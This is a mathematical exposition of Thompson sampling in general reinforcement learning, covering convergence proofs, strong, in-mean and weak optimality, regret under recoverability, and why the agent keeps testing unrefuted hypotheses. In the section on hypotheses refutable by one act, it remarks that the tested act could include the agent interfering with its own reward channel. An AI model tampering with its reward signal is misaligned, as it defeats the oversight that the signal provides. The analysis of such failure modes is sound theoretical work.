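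If the horizon stays fixed, drawing at every step need not prevent convergence. The chance of completing the walk, one in $2.4\times10^{15}$, is still a positive constant, and the disagreement on the agent's path eventually becomes smaller than any such constant. Leike and colleagues even expect that an agent that draws at every step could reach a stronger form of optimality, given strong assumptions about the discount function. But if the horizon grows, the agent can fail. With weights $1/t^2$ and a horizon of about $99t$ steps, the probabilities $0.2^{99t}$ of completing a walk add up to less than $10^{-69}$ over all $t$, so the agent would almost certainly never complete one. Committing to each draw for an effective horizon keeps the chance at 0.2 however long the corridor becomes, so the theorem needs no condition on how fast the horizon grows.

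### Where the proof needs a countable class that contains the truth

The proof of Lemma 5 divides by $w(\mu)$, the prior probability of the true environment. If the true environment is outside the class, $w(\mu)$ is zero and the mixture may give zero probability to what happens, so its predictions need not merge with the true probabilities.

Putting the truth into a continuous class doesn't help, at least for this proof. Suppose a coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, and the true bias is 0.8. The mixture's prediction for the next toss converges to 0.8. But the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.8 has true probability 1, and the mixture gives it probability 0 after any number of tosses, so the distance $D_\infty$ stays at 1. No prior avoids this for all biases at once, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes. Also, no finite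 set of hypotheses holds nearly all the weight, so there is no $w_{\min}$.

The argument also does not show how long convergence takes. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives no rate, and the convergence time depends on $w_{\min}$, which can be arbitrarily small. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

Convergence rates do exist under much stronger assumptions. *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal, 2024) studies an agent that sees the state of its environment and is unsure only about a parameter with finitely many possible values. It assumes that the agent reliably gets evidence against wrong values and can get from any part of the state space to any other, which excludes traps. The expected shortfall then goes to zero exponentially fast, and the posterior weight of the true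 value goes to 1. In a general environment, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis can fail even to approach 1, because two hypotheses may differ only in what follows an action that the agent has no reason to take, like pressing button d.

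## What does the guarantee promise, and what does it leave out?

The main theorem is that the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero at its resampling steps. This is one of three common definitions of learning to act optimally. The definitions differ in which serious errors they allow, and Thompson sampling doesn't satisfy all three.

### Three forms of optimality

Let $\Delta_t = V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$ be the shortfall of policy $\pi$ at step $t$. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak form of asymptotic optimality, and Leike and colleagues work with an in-mean form. A policy has one of these properties in a class of environments if the condition holds for every true environment $\mu$ in the class:

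- strong: $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1
- in mean: $\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[\Delta_t] \to 0$
- weak: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1

Suppose there are two levers, one that always gives 1 and one that always gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Four patterns of error show how the forms differ.

| When the agent pulls the bad lever | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
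| At each step $t$, with probability $1/t$ | yes | yes | yes |
| In runs of two, starting a run at each step $t$ with probability $1/t$ | no | yes | yes |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | no | no | yes |
| For each $k \ge 1$, with probability $1/k$, at every step from $2^k$ to $2^{k+1}-1$ | no | yes | no |

Even a strongly optimal agent may keep making errors. If it pulls the bad lever for a single step with probability $1/t$ at each step $t$, it does so infinitely often, because $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \cdots$ is infinite. But the value at step $t$ is an average over the agent's possible next actions, so it falls short of the optimal value by at most $1/t$.

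This changes when the bad pulls come in runs of two. After the first bad pull in each run, we can tell from the history that another will follow, so the shortfall is at least 0.1 infinitely often. Thompson sampling lacks the strong form for the same reason. Once it starts testing a hypothesis, it continues, as Leike and colleagues show with an example about a locked path.

An agent that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a shortfall of at least 0.1 at predictable times, so its expected shortfall doesn't tend to zero. But by step 1,000,000 it has made only 20 errors, each adding at most 1 to the total shortfall, so the average is at most 0.00002. In the last row, the expected shortfall tends to zero but the average doesn't. The chance of being in a bad stretch is 1/19 at step 1,000,000 and keeps falling, but infinitely many stretches turn out bad, and at the end of each one the agent has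 spent half its steps so far on the bad lever.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can achieve the strong form in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. Suppose "up" always gives 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, three "downs" in a row create a shortfall of about 0.14, so after some point a strongly optimal agent must never go down three times in a row. Now take an environment that is the same up to that point, but in which the third "down" in a row, and every "down" after it, then gives 1. Going down is now worth 0.81, but the agent still never goes down three times in a row, because its history is the same in both environments, and it keeps collecting at most 0.5.

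A randomised policy can avoid this by letting its probability of exploring shrink towards zero while never ceasing to explore altogether. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed such an agent, Inq, for bounded effective horizons.

### Is Thompson sampling weakly optimal?

Leike and colleagues explicitly left this question open, and their shortened 2017 version again claims only the in-mean form. Cohen and colleagues (2019) write in their introduction that the 2016 paper proved the agent weakly optimal in all computable environments, but this looks like a mistake. Catt (2022) gives both descriptions in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. One chapter repeats the 2019 sentence, while the abstract and a later review of such agents call Thompson sampling optimal in mean. Neither passage adds a proof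 of the weak form, and Catt's list of open problems doesn't include the question.

It can't be right for every discount function, in any case. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, a quarter of the discount weight from step $t$ on lies on the next $t/3$ steps. Suppose again that "up" gives 0.5 and "down" gives 0, and that infinitely many hypotheses promise a reward of 1 after a run of "downs" of that length, each from a different step on. The agent never runs out of such hypotheses to test. A test that starts at step 3,000 lasts 1,000 steps, which is a quarter of the agent's life by the time it ends. Every such test brings the average shortfall back up to at least 1/64. (For these weights, Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments.)

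Geometric discounting doesn't guarantee the weak form either, as a small change to the earlier two-door example shows. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$. From some late step on, each block begins with the agent choosing a door and receiving a reward of 1 or 0 from a coin behind it. The two hypotheses have equal weight.

- Under $\mu$, the truth, the right coin pays with probability $0.5 + 5/t^{0.6}$, where $t$ is the step at which the block began, and the left coin with probability 0.5. Under $\rho$ it is the other way round.
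- For the first 60% of the block, the agent then gets 0.5 at every step.
- For the last 40%, it gets 1 at every step behind the right door. Behind the left door it gets 0.5, unless it presses a switch, which gives 1 under $\mu$ and 0 under $\rho$.

Under $\mu$ the right door is better because of its coin. Under $\rho$ the left door is better, although going left gives up half the reward in the last part of the block. That reward comes so late that discounting makes it worth less than the coin. For a block that starts at step 10,000, it is worth 0.018 after discounting, compared with 0.020 for the coin. So the agent goes right when it draws $\mu$, goes left and presses nothing when it draws $\rho$, and never tries the switch. The coins' biases shrink too fast to show which hypothesis is true, so the agent never rules out either. Whenever it draws $\rho$, it gets 0.5 instead of 1 for 40% of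 the block. If both weights stay near a half, the average shortfall stays near 0.1.

As with the original doors, the problem may not arise for a richer class. The question is still open for the class of all computable environments with a slowly growing or constant horizon, which is probably the case Cohen and colleagues had in mind.

### Optimal from here on

All three forms compare the agent with the best policy from its current history. Suppose the agent has fallen into a trap where every action gives 0 reward forever. The optimal value and the agent's value are then both 0, so the shortfall is 0. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent that steered into such a "hell" would count as optimal, and they considered this unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. Catt gives a starker example, an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives 0 from then on.

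The forms of the guarantee also don't constrain behaviour over any finite stretch of time. An agent that wastes its first billion steps can still be asymptotically optimal, even if it permanently loses something in the process. Leike and colleagues point out a tension between discounting, which makes the agent care mostly about the near future, and the guarantee, which concerns only the distant future.

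### Regret and recoverability

Regret compares the agent with a policy that knew the environment from the start. Over $m$ steps, it is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big].$$

There is no discounting, and both sums begin at step 1. If the best policy gets 1 at every step, an agent that falls into the pit immediately has regret $m$. Regret is sublinear if $R_m/m$ tends to zero, meaning that the average loss per step vanishes. In environments with traps no learner can guarantee this, so Leike and colleagues add an assumption that they call recoverability:

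$$\sup_\pi\Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})]\Big|\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Both terms are averages of the best value still attainable at step $t$. One is taken over histories produced by the optimal policy, and the other over histories produced by any policy, even the worst. In a recoverable environment the difference disappears, so an agent that switches to the optimal policy late can expect nearly as much value from then on as if it had followed that policy from the start.

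This is much harder to satisfy under geometric discounting than it looks. Suppose the agent gets 1 at every step while it stands on a certain spot, gets 0 elsewhere, and can stray at most ten steps away. It can always walk back, so there is no trap. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, the best value is 1 on the spot and $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, ten steps away. This difference of 0.65 doesn't shrink over time, so the environment isn't recoverable. For it to be recoverable, the way back would have to get ever shorter as time went on.

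With the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon grows, so the same ten steps matter less over time, taking away about 0.049 of the value at step 10,000 and 0.005 at step 1,000,000. Leike and colleagues note that under a growing horizon, every finite-state, partially observable MDP is recoverable if it is "weakly communicating", meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. A bandit is recoverable under any discounting because past pulls don't affect the rewards available from later ones.

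Their Theorem 11 shows that every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than $t$.

The proof compares the agent with the policy that collects the most reward in $m$ steps. Let $d_k$ be that policy's expected reward at step $k$ minus the agent's. By recoverability, the two policies end up in situations with nearly the same optimal value. The agent nearly attains that value, and the other policy can't exceed it. So for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a step $t_0$ such that, for every $t \ge t_0$, the discounted average of the differences from step $t$ on, $(\gamma_t d_t+\gamma_{t+1}d_{t+1}+\cdots)/\Gamma_t$, is below $\varepsilon$.

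The last step is to turn the bound on discounted sums into a bound on the undiscounted sum. Since the inequality holds from every starting point $t$, we can add up many copies of it, weighted so that each step counts equally. This works except near the end, over about one effective horizon. The total loss over $m$ steps is therefore at most $t_0$ for the early steps, plus $\varepsilon$ for each step from $t_0$ to $m$, plus $H_m(\varepsilon)$ times $(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$ for the end.

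For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t_0 = 1{,}000$. Over a million steps, the three terms are 1,000, about 9,990 and about 45, so the average loss is at most about 1.1% of the largest possible reward. Dividing by $m$ and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink proves the theorem.

Each condition on the discount function rules out a way for the guarantee to fail. Steps with zero weight don't affect the agent's objective, so it may do anything there. If the weights swing up and down, it may save its low-reward actions for steps with little weight. If the horizon grows in proportion to $t$, a single exploration can take up a fixed fraction of the agent's lifetime. Recoverability matters even for an agent that fully knows its environment. If an agent must choose irreversibly between a reward of 0.5 per step for ever and ten steps of 0 followed by 1 per step for ever, the optimal policy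 for $\gamma = 0.9$ takes the 0.5, because waiting is worth only 0.35. Its regret then grows by half a unit per step.

Leike and colleagues combine Theorem 11 with their main theorem to conclude, in Corollary 15, that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment, given the same conditions on discounting. But the proof uses the main theorem at every $t$, and the two-door example shows that resampling steps alone aren't enough. The best attainable value in mid-block is the same behind either door, because an informed agent behind the left one would press the switch. The environment is therefore recoverable, and the discounting is geometric. Yet the agent loses 0.5 per step for 40% of every block in which it draws $\rho$, so with weights near a half, its regret grows by about 0.1 per step on average. The corollary holds in classes where the shortfall also vanishes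 between draws. A slower sequence such as $\varepsilon_t = 1/\log t$ would remove this counterexample, because the coins would then have to differ by enough to refute $\rho$.

Conversely, low regret doesn't imply optimality in mean. The agent in the table that pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 20 after a million steps. But its shortfall is at least 0.1 every time it is about to make one of these errors.

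### By the Bayes-optimal agent's own standard

Bayes-optimality uses a different yardstick, the value at the very start, averaged over the prior. The machine with one safe lever and $n$ uncertain ones showed how badly Thompson sampling can do by it. Suppose the safe lever gives $1-c$. Leike and colleagues give the condition $c < (1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ for the Bayes-optimal agent to stay with the safe lever for ever. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this means $c$ below about 0.091. (The condition is right for three or more uncertain levers. With two, a single failure reveals the good one, and the threshold drops to 0.05.)

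With 100 uncertain levers and $c = 0.03$, the Bayes-optimal agent has value 0.97. The Thompson agent's first draw is right with probability 1/100, and a wrong draw wastes a whole block of at least 44 steps, so its value is about 0.01.

The result is very different if we count mistakes, meaning pulls of any lever other than the best one. In *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, Sellke and Valiant (2026) prove that Thompson sampling with a fresh draw before every pull makes at most twice as many mistakes, on average over the prior, as any other policy. This confirms a conjecture from 2014, and an early version of the AI model GPT-5.6 found the proof. The factor of two cannot be improved, even with only two levers.

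Their theorem assumes that the levers are independent, so that pulling one gives no information about the others. The 100 levers are not independent, because exactly one of them is good, but we can count the mistakes directly. An agent that draws a new sample before each pull never repeats a failed lever, so it makes 49.5 mistakes on average, and no policy can average fewer. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the safe lever, which is never the best one, so it makes a mistake at every step.

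Adding the mixture $\xi$ to the class with a prior of 0.99 nearly closes the gap in value. With the original three levers, this raises the Thompson agent's initial value from 0.505 to about 0.965. But the agent then needs 100 draws on average before it first tries an uncertain lever, which takes over 4,000 steps. The guarantee still holds because it sets no deadline for learning.

Leike and colleagues don't consider the Bayesian standard definitive, because it depends on the prior. They cite Leike and Hutter's earlier result that a bad enough prior can make a Bayes-optimal agent follow almost any policy, even a poor one, as long as it earns some reward.

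### Rates, and classes that are not countable

In-mean optimality resembles the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory. For any tolerance and any small probability, there is a time after which the agent falls short of optimal value by more than the tolerance with at most that probability. Standard guarantees of this kind also bound how long that takes, but no such bound exists here. The theorem also doesn't cover a continuum of hypotheses, for the reason given in the example of the coin with unknown bias.

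Both gaps close in a much narrower setting, an MDP with finitely many states that restarts after every $H$ steps. Restarting rules out lasting traps, since the worst a mistake can do is ruin one episode. The agent draws a model from its posterior at the start of each episode and follows that model's optimal policy to the end. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, its regret is of order

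$$\sqrt{SAH^3K},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a term that stops mattering as $K$ grows. No algorithm can have a better rate on the hardest priors. The earlier bound for arbitrary priors was larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, the formula gives an average loss of $632/\sqrt K$ per episode. After a million episodes this is 0.63 out of a possible 20, leaving out constants and logarithms.

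Their prior may be spread over a continuum and need not put any extra probability near the truth. This works because they assume that the true model $M^*$ was itself drawn from the prior. Given the history, the sampled model $M_k$ and the true one then have the same distribution, so their optimal values agree on average. If $\pi_k$ is the policy that the agent follows in episode $k$, its expected loss is

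$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_{M^*}-V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}\big].$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the reward the sampled model predicts for its own best policy and the reward that policy earns. The agent gathers data on this gap whenever it acts. Unlike the proof for general environments, this argument doesn't require dividing by the prior probability of the true environment.

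The bound only limits regret averaged over the prior, so regret may be much larger in an environment that the prior makes unlikely. The theorem of Leike and colleagues holds for each true environment in the class, but it gives no rate of convergence. Nobody has yet proved a regret rate for plain posterior sampling that holds in each true environment, even for small MDPs that restart. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) reports that no worst-case regret bound is known for a fixed true MDP.

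They do prove that a modified agent's regret grows only like $\log K$ in any fixed MDP that has a single optimal policy and whose states are all reachable. This agent draws a model only to decide whether to explore. If the drawn model's best policy is also best according to the data so far, the agent exploits. Otherwise it runs a separate exploration policy for one episode. The agent also does a small amount of forced exploration.

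Separating the two decisions makes sense because a sampled model's optimal policy may gather information poorly. Suppose the machine with 100 uncertain levers had one more lever that always gives 0 but displays the number of the good lever. Pulling it once would replace dozens of trials, but Thompson sampling never pulls it because it isn't the best choice under any hypothesis. Leike and colleagues describe this as a general weakness that Lattimore and Szepesvári had pointed out. They say it went unnoticed because it doesn't arise in ordinary bandits and MDPs.

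### A truth outside the class

The theorem assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. This assumption may fail if the agent is part of the world it is learning about, even if its hypotheses include every computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers, so a world that produces AIXI's own actions isn't among them. A Thompson agent with the same class of environments has a similar problem, because it has to sample from a posterior over all of them.

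Wyeth and Hutter show that a single mixture used to predict both the agent's actions and its percepts can fail even when each percept simply copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the mixture never reliably assigns high probability to the next percept being a copy. They don't know whether their agent would ever choose such a sequence. A rescaled version of the mixture learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are.

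A more thorough repair is to change the class by using a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult it, and answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. With this oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so the true environment can be in the class again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this to define agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. The agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities if the true universe is in the class, and the paper constructs a class that meets this condition and includes all computable universes.

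These agents plan with the whole mixture instead of using Thompson sampling, but the repair concerns the hypotheses, not the rule for acting on them. The repaired agents still have unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter think it is unclear how such a theory would treat a self-improving agent.

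## Why must the agent act on every hypothesis it has not refuted?

The convergence proof requires the agent to act on every hypothesis that keeps a positive weight, because this gives the lower bound that the proof divides by. The agent goes on drawing each such hypothesis and following its optimal policy, even if the hypothesis is false and improbable and testing it loses reward.

### The odds settle, but the draws go on

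The posterior odds of a hypothesis $\nu$ against the truth $\mu$ are

$$\frac{w(\nu\mid h_{<t})}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})}=\frac{w(\nu)}{w(\mu)}\cdot\frac{\nu(h_{<t})}{\mu(h_{<t})}.$$

The mixture $\xi$ cancels, so the other hypotheses don't affect these odds. For the lever that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in truth and 0.4 under $\nu$, each 1 halves the odds and each 0 triples them. The average factor is $0.8\times\tfrac12+0.2\times3=1$. It would be below 1 if $\nu$ also assigned positive probability to a percept that never occurs in $\mu$. So the odds never rise on average (they form a supermartingale), and they converge, just as the inverse weight of the truth does in the convergence proof.

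The proof showed that the weight of $\nu$ also converges. If the limit is zero, the evidence has refuted $\nu$. If the limit is positive, the weight never falls below some constant $c>0$, so the agent draws $\nu$ with probability at least $c$ at every resampling step.

The argument is completed by Paul Lévy's conditional version of the second Borel–Cantelli lemma. In the standard lemma, if the probabilities of independent events have an infinite sum, then infinitely many of the events occur with probability 1. The conditional version is needed because the agent's draws are dependent, since each one affects what the agent sees next and so the later weights. It implies that, with probability 1, the agent draws $\nu$ infinitely often if the weights of $\nu$ at the resampling steps have an infinite sum, and only finitely often if the sum is finite. A lower bound of $c$ on these weights makes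 their sum infinite, so the agent draws $\nu$ infinitely often.

An agent may not explore enough if its chance of exploring shrinks over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent that explores at random with probability $1/t$ may fail to learn about things it can observe only at exponentially rare steps. Suppose a door responds only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and exploring at such a step means trying the door. The expected number of tries is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots=1$, and the agent has a 29% chance of never trying the door. A Thompson agent with a hypothesis of weight 0.01 that favours the door has the same 1% chance of trying it at every opportunity, however rare these become, so the probability that it never tries the door is zero.

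The agent eventually stops drawing a false hypothesis if enough evidence against it arrives regardless of what the agent does. For example, if the agent starts with equal weights, draws a hypothesis at each step and always sees the result of the 0.8 lever, it draws the false hypothesis fewer than six times on average.

### A hypothesis that only one act can refute

Let $A$ be an action or sequence of actions the agent has never taken. Let $\nu_A$ be a hypothesis that matches the true environment $\mu$ exactly until the agent does $A$ and differs from it afterwards. On every history without $A$, $\nu_A$ and $\mu$ give the percepts the same probability, so the odds of $\nu_A$ against $\mu$ stay at $w(\nu_A)/w(\mu)$ until the agent does $A$, however many observations it collects.

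Suppose $\mu$ has a prior probability of 0.2 and $\nu_A$ has one of 0.0002. The odds of $\nu_A$ against $\mu$ then stay at 1 to 1,000 for as long as the agent leaves $A$ alone. If the agent refutes all its other hypotheses in the meantime, the weight of $\nu_A$ rises to 1/1,001. This weight could also fall for a while, but it stays proportional to the weight of $\mu$, which by Ville's inequality has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value.

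Suppose the agent receives 0.7 at every step, while under $\nu_A$ it would receive 1 at every step after doing $A$. The optimal policy for $\nu_A$ begins with $A$, so the agent does $A$ the first time it draws $\nu_A$, which eventually happens with probability 1. $A$ could be anything the agent can do, including interfering with its own reward channel.

A Thompson agent eventually tries $A$ even if it gives a pessimistic hypothesis much more weight than $\nu_A$. Let $\nu_A$ have weight 0.001, let another hypothesis with weight 0.5 make $A$ lead to a reward of 0 for ever, and let $A$ change nothing under the rest. A Bayes-optimal agent averages over these hypotheses and values $A$ at $0.001\times1+0.5\times0+0.499\times0.7$, or about 0.35, so it keeps its current reward of 0.7. A Thompson agent acts on one hypothesis at a time. It avoids $A$ when it draws the pessimistic hypothesis, but that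 hypothesis has no effect on its actions when it draws $\nu_A$. It therefore does $A$ after about 1,000 draws, although by its own weights disaster is 500 times as probable as success.

How often the agent repeats the act depends on how decisive the result is. If a reward of 1 was certain under $\nu_A$ and the agent gets 0, one try refutes the hypothesis. If the results are noisy, the agent never stops trying. Suppose a safe lever always gives 0.5, and a second lever gives 1 with probability 0.8 under $\nu$ but actually does so with probability 0.4. The agent starts with equal weights and draws a hypothesis before every pull. Only pulls of the second lever give evidence about it, so between them the weight of $\nu$ stays fixed at some positive number, and another pull always follows. Each pull typically multiplies the odds of $\nu$ by about 0.68, so the wait for the next pull grows about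 1.5 times longer. The first million draws lead to roughly 35 pulls of the second lever. The agent keeps acting on $\nu$ forever and refutes it only in the limit, as its weight tends to zero.

*Thompson sampling* (2026) proves that when Thompson sampling uses Gaussian draws in a bandit problem, the number of times the agent pulls an inferior lever typically follows the Lai–Robbins formula. This formula grows like the logarithm of time and gives the smallest average number of such pulls that a generally good bandit algorithm can have. If the agent draws from distributions of other shapes, the typical number can grow arbitrarily slowly. The average can then be much higher than the typical number, because a few unlucky runs contain a great many pulls.

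### What "every" leaves out

The agent never draws a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero. This may rule out many tests in a small, handwritten class of hypotheses, but it rules out few in the class of all computable environments. If one program computes the true environment and another can detect when the agent has carried out a certain plan, a third can copy the true environment until that moment and give a reward of 1 from then on. Every such program has a positive prior probability.

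More importantly, the hypothesis's optimal policy must include the act. Otherwise the agent may draw the hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it, as with button d in the earlier example. If the agent already receives a reward of 1 at every step, no hypothesis can make an untried act strictly better, so the agent no longer has to try one.

Discounting also limits which plans are worth trying. If a plan brings no reward for $k$ steps and then 1 at every step, its value under geometric discounting is $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that normally receives 0.7 per step follows such a plan only if $k$ is at most 3, since $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. An agent that normally receives 0.05 accepts a delay of up to 28 steps. If the effective horizon grows, every fixed delay eventually becomes acceptable. With weights $1/t^2$, the agent that receives 0.7 accepts a delay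 of about 430 steps at step 1,000 and about 430,000 at step 1,000,000.

The opportunity to act on a hypothesis also has to recur. Suppose a hypothesis has weight 0.001, and under it a door opens only at step 1,000,000. The agent can use the door only if it is following that hypothesis at that step, so it misses the door with probability 0.999. Afterwards, following the hypothesis no longer involves any unusual action, so drawing it again changes nothing.

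Finally, the agent must be able to finish the plan. A plan that brings reward only after the block ends is worth at most $\varepsilon_t$, so it can't be optimal if the agent's usual rewards are worth more. In that case, an optimal plan that brings no reward until it is complete must fit within the block. But a plan can be optimal at any length if the usual rewards continue while the agent carries it out. Suppose such a plan takes 100 particular actions in a row. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t=1/t$, the blocks become that long only from about step 34,000 on. Before then, the agent has to draw a hypothesis that favours the plan at least twice in succession, unless it can resume the plan the next time it draws a suitable hypothesis, as it could with a half-built bridge that stays half built. Since $\varepsilon_t$ tends to zero, the blocks eventually become long enough for any plan of fixed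 length.

### The Bayes-optimal agent may stop testing

A Bayes-optimal agent can keep a hypothesis at positive weight forever without acting on it. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can be suboptimal and extended the result to any fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

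The proof, as Leike presents it in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, begins with an environment $\mu$ in which the agent can stay at home and receive a reward of 0.5 at every step. It can also enter a tunnel, where it receives nothing until it returns home. The tunnel is longer the later the agent enters. An agent that enters at step $t$ returns with only a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight it had at step $t$, so its value on entering is at most $1/t$.

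Suppose the Bayes-optimal agent entered the tunnel infinitely often. On its own path, its estimate of its own value converges to the true value, so at late steps it would expect almost no value when it entered. Staying at home is worth 0.5 in $\mu$. Because $\mu$ is deterministic and true, its weight never falls below its prior probability $w(\mu)$, so the agent estimates that staying at home is worth at least $w(\mu)/2$. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01, that is 0.005. Once $1/t$ and the error in the estimate add up to less than this, entering can't be the agent's best option. So there is a step $t_0$ after which it never enters again.

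Now suppose the true environment is identical to $\mu$ up to $t_0$, but entering the tunnel after $t_0$ gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The agent's experience and behaviour are the same as before. It receives 0.5 when it could receive 1, so its shortfall is exactly 0.5 at every later step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Cohen and colleagues give a simpler example with numbers. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can take action 0, which always gives 0.5, or action 1, which gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The prior probability of each $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ is $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$, and the remaining 1/2 goes to the hypothesis that action 1 never pays. At step 0 there is a chance of 1/4 that action 1 pays already. Trying it once, and going back to action 0 after a failure, is worth

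$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875,$$

which is more than the 0.5 for never trying. The agent should therefore explore early on.

If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, this refutes every $i$ up to 100. "Never" now has probability 102/103. Even if action 1 were certain to work under all the remaining hypotheses, another test would be worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.9\times0.5+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455.$$

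The agent therefore never tests again. The same calculation shows that a failure at step 8 or later is enough to end the testing, so the failure need not come as late as step 100. By its own standard, the agent is right to stop. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when exploration can destroy it.

A bad prior can prevent almost all testing. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows, as mentioned earlier, that a Bayes-optimal agent may follow almost any policy. It uses a "dogmatic prior", which gives a large weight to the hypothesis that any departure from a particular policy leads to zero reward for ever. As long as that policy yields some reward, the agent never departs from it and so never learns that the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis has weight 0.999, a Thompson agent acts on it in 99.9% of its draws.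 But if the policy is not optimal under the other hypotheses, the agent departs from it after about 1,000 draws on average, and the first reward it receives afterwards refutes the hypothesis.

The Bayes-optimal agent does explore enough in some environments. Leike recalls Hutter's result that it is strongly optimal in the class of ergodic MDPs with finitely many states if its effective horizon grows without limit. Exploring such an environment to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps. With weights $1/t^2$, for example, 1,000 steps of exploration at step 100,000 take up only about 1% of the remaining discount weight. In a general environment, the necessary exploration can get longer as the horizon grows, as the tunnel does.

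### A path that might open later

Leike and colleagues use a similar class of environments, developed with Stuart Armstrong, to show that Thompson sampling keeps testing and is not strongly optimal. The agent can stay where it is and receive 0.5 at every step, or take two unrewarded steps along a path. If the path is locked, coming back takes a third unrewarded step. In the version used here, an open path leads to a place where the agent receives 1 at every step. Under hypothesis $k$ the path opens at step $k$, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and under one more hypothesis it never opens. With $\gamma=0.9$, an open path is worth $0.9^2=0.81$, so under hypothesis $k$ it is best to wait until step $k$ and then go.

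Suppose the path in fact never opens. A failed try at step $s$ refutes every $k$ up to $s$ but gives no evidence against any later $k$. Infinitely many hypotheses always remain, and each has a weight at least as large as its prior probability.

To see how often the agent tries, give "never" a prior probability of 1/2 and each $k$ a prior probability of $1/(2k(k+1))$. Since $1/(k(k+1))=1/k-1/(k+1)$, the hypotheses with $k>s$ have a total prior probability of $1/(2(s+1))$. After a failure at step $s$, the posterior probability that the path will open at some later step is

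$$\frac{1/(2(s+1))}{1/2+1/(2(s+1))}=\frac{1}{s+2}.$$

At a later step $t$, only the hypotheses with $k$ between $s$ and $t$ send the agent down the path at once. Their share of the posterior is

$$\frac{t-s}{(s+2)(t+1)}\approx\frac1s\Big(1-\frac st\Big).$$

Let the agent draw every 10 steps. The expected number of draws that send it down the path between step $s$ and step $xs$ is then the sum of these probabilities, which for large $s$ is close to

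$$\frac{1}{10s}\int_s^{xs}\Big(1-\frac st\Big)dt=\frac{x-1-\ln x}{10}.$$

This reaches 1 when $x$ is about 13.6, so the step number grows roughly 14-fold from one try to the next. The timing varies a lot. The probability that the agent reaches step $xs$ without another try is $e^{-(x-1-\ln x)/10}$, so the median factor is about 10 and the average is about 13. After a failure at step 100, for example, the next try is as likely to come before step 1,030 as after it.

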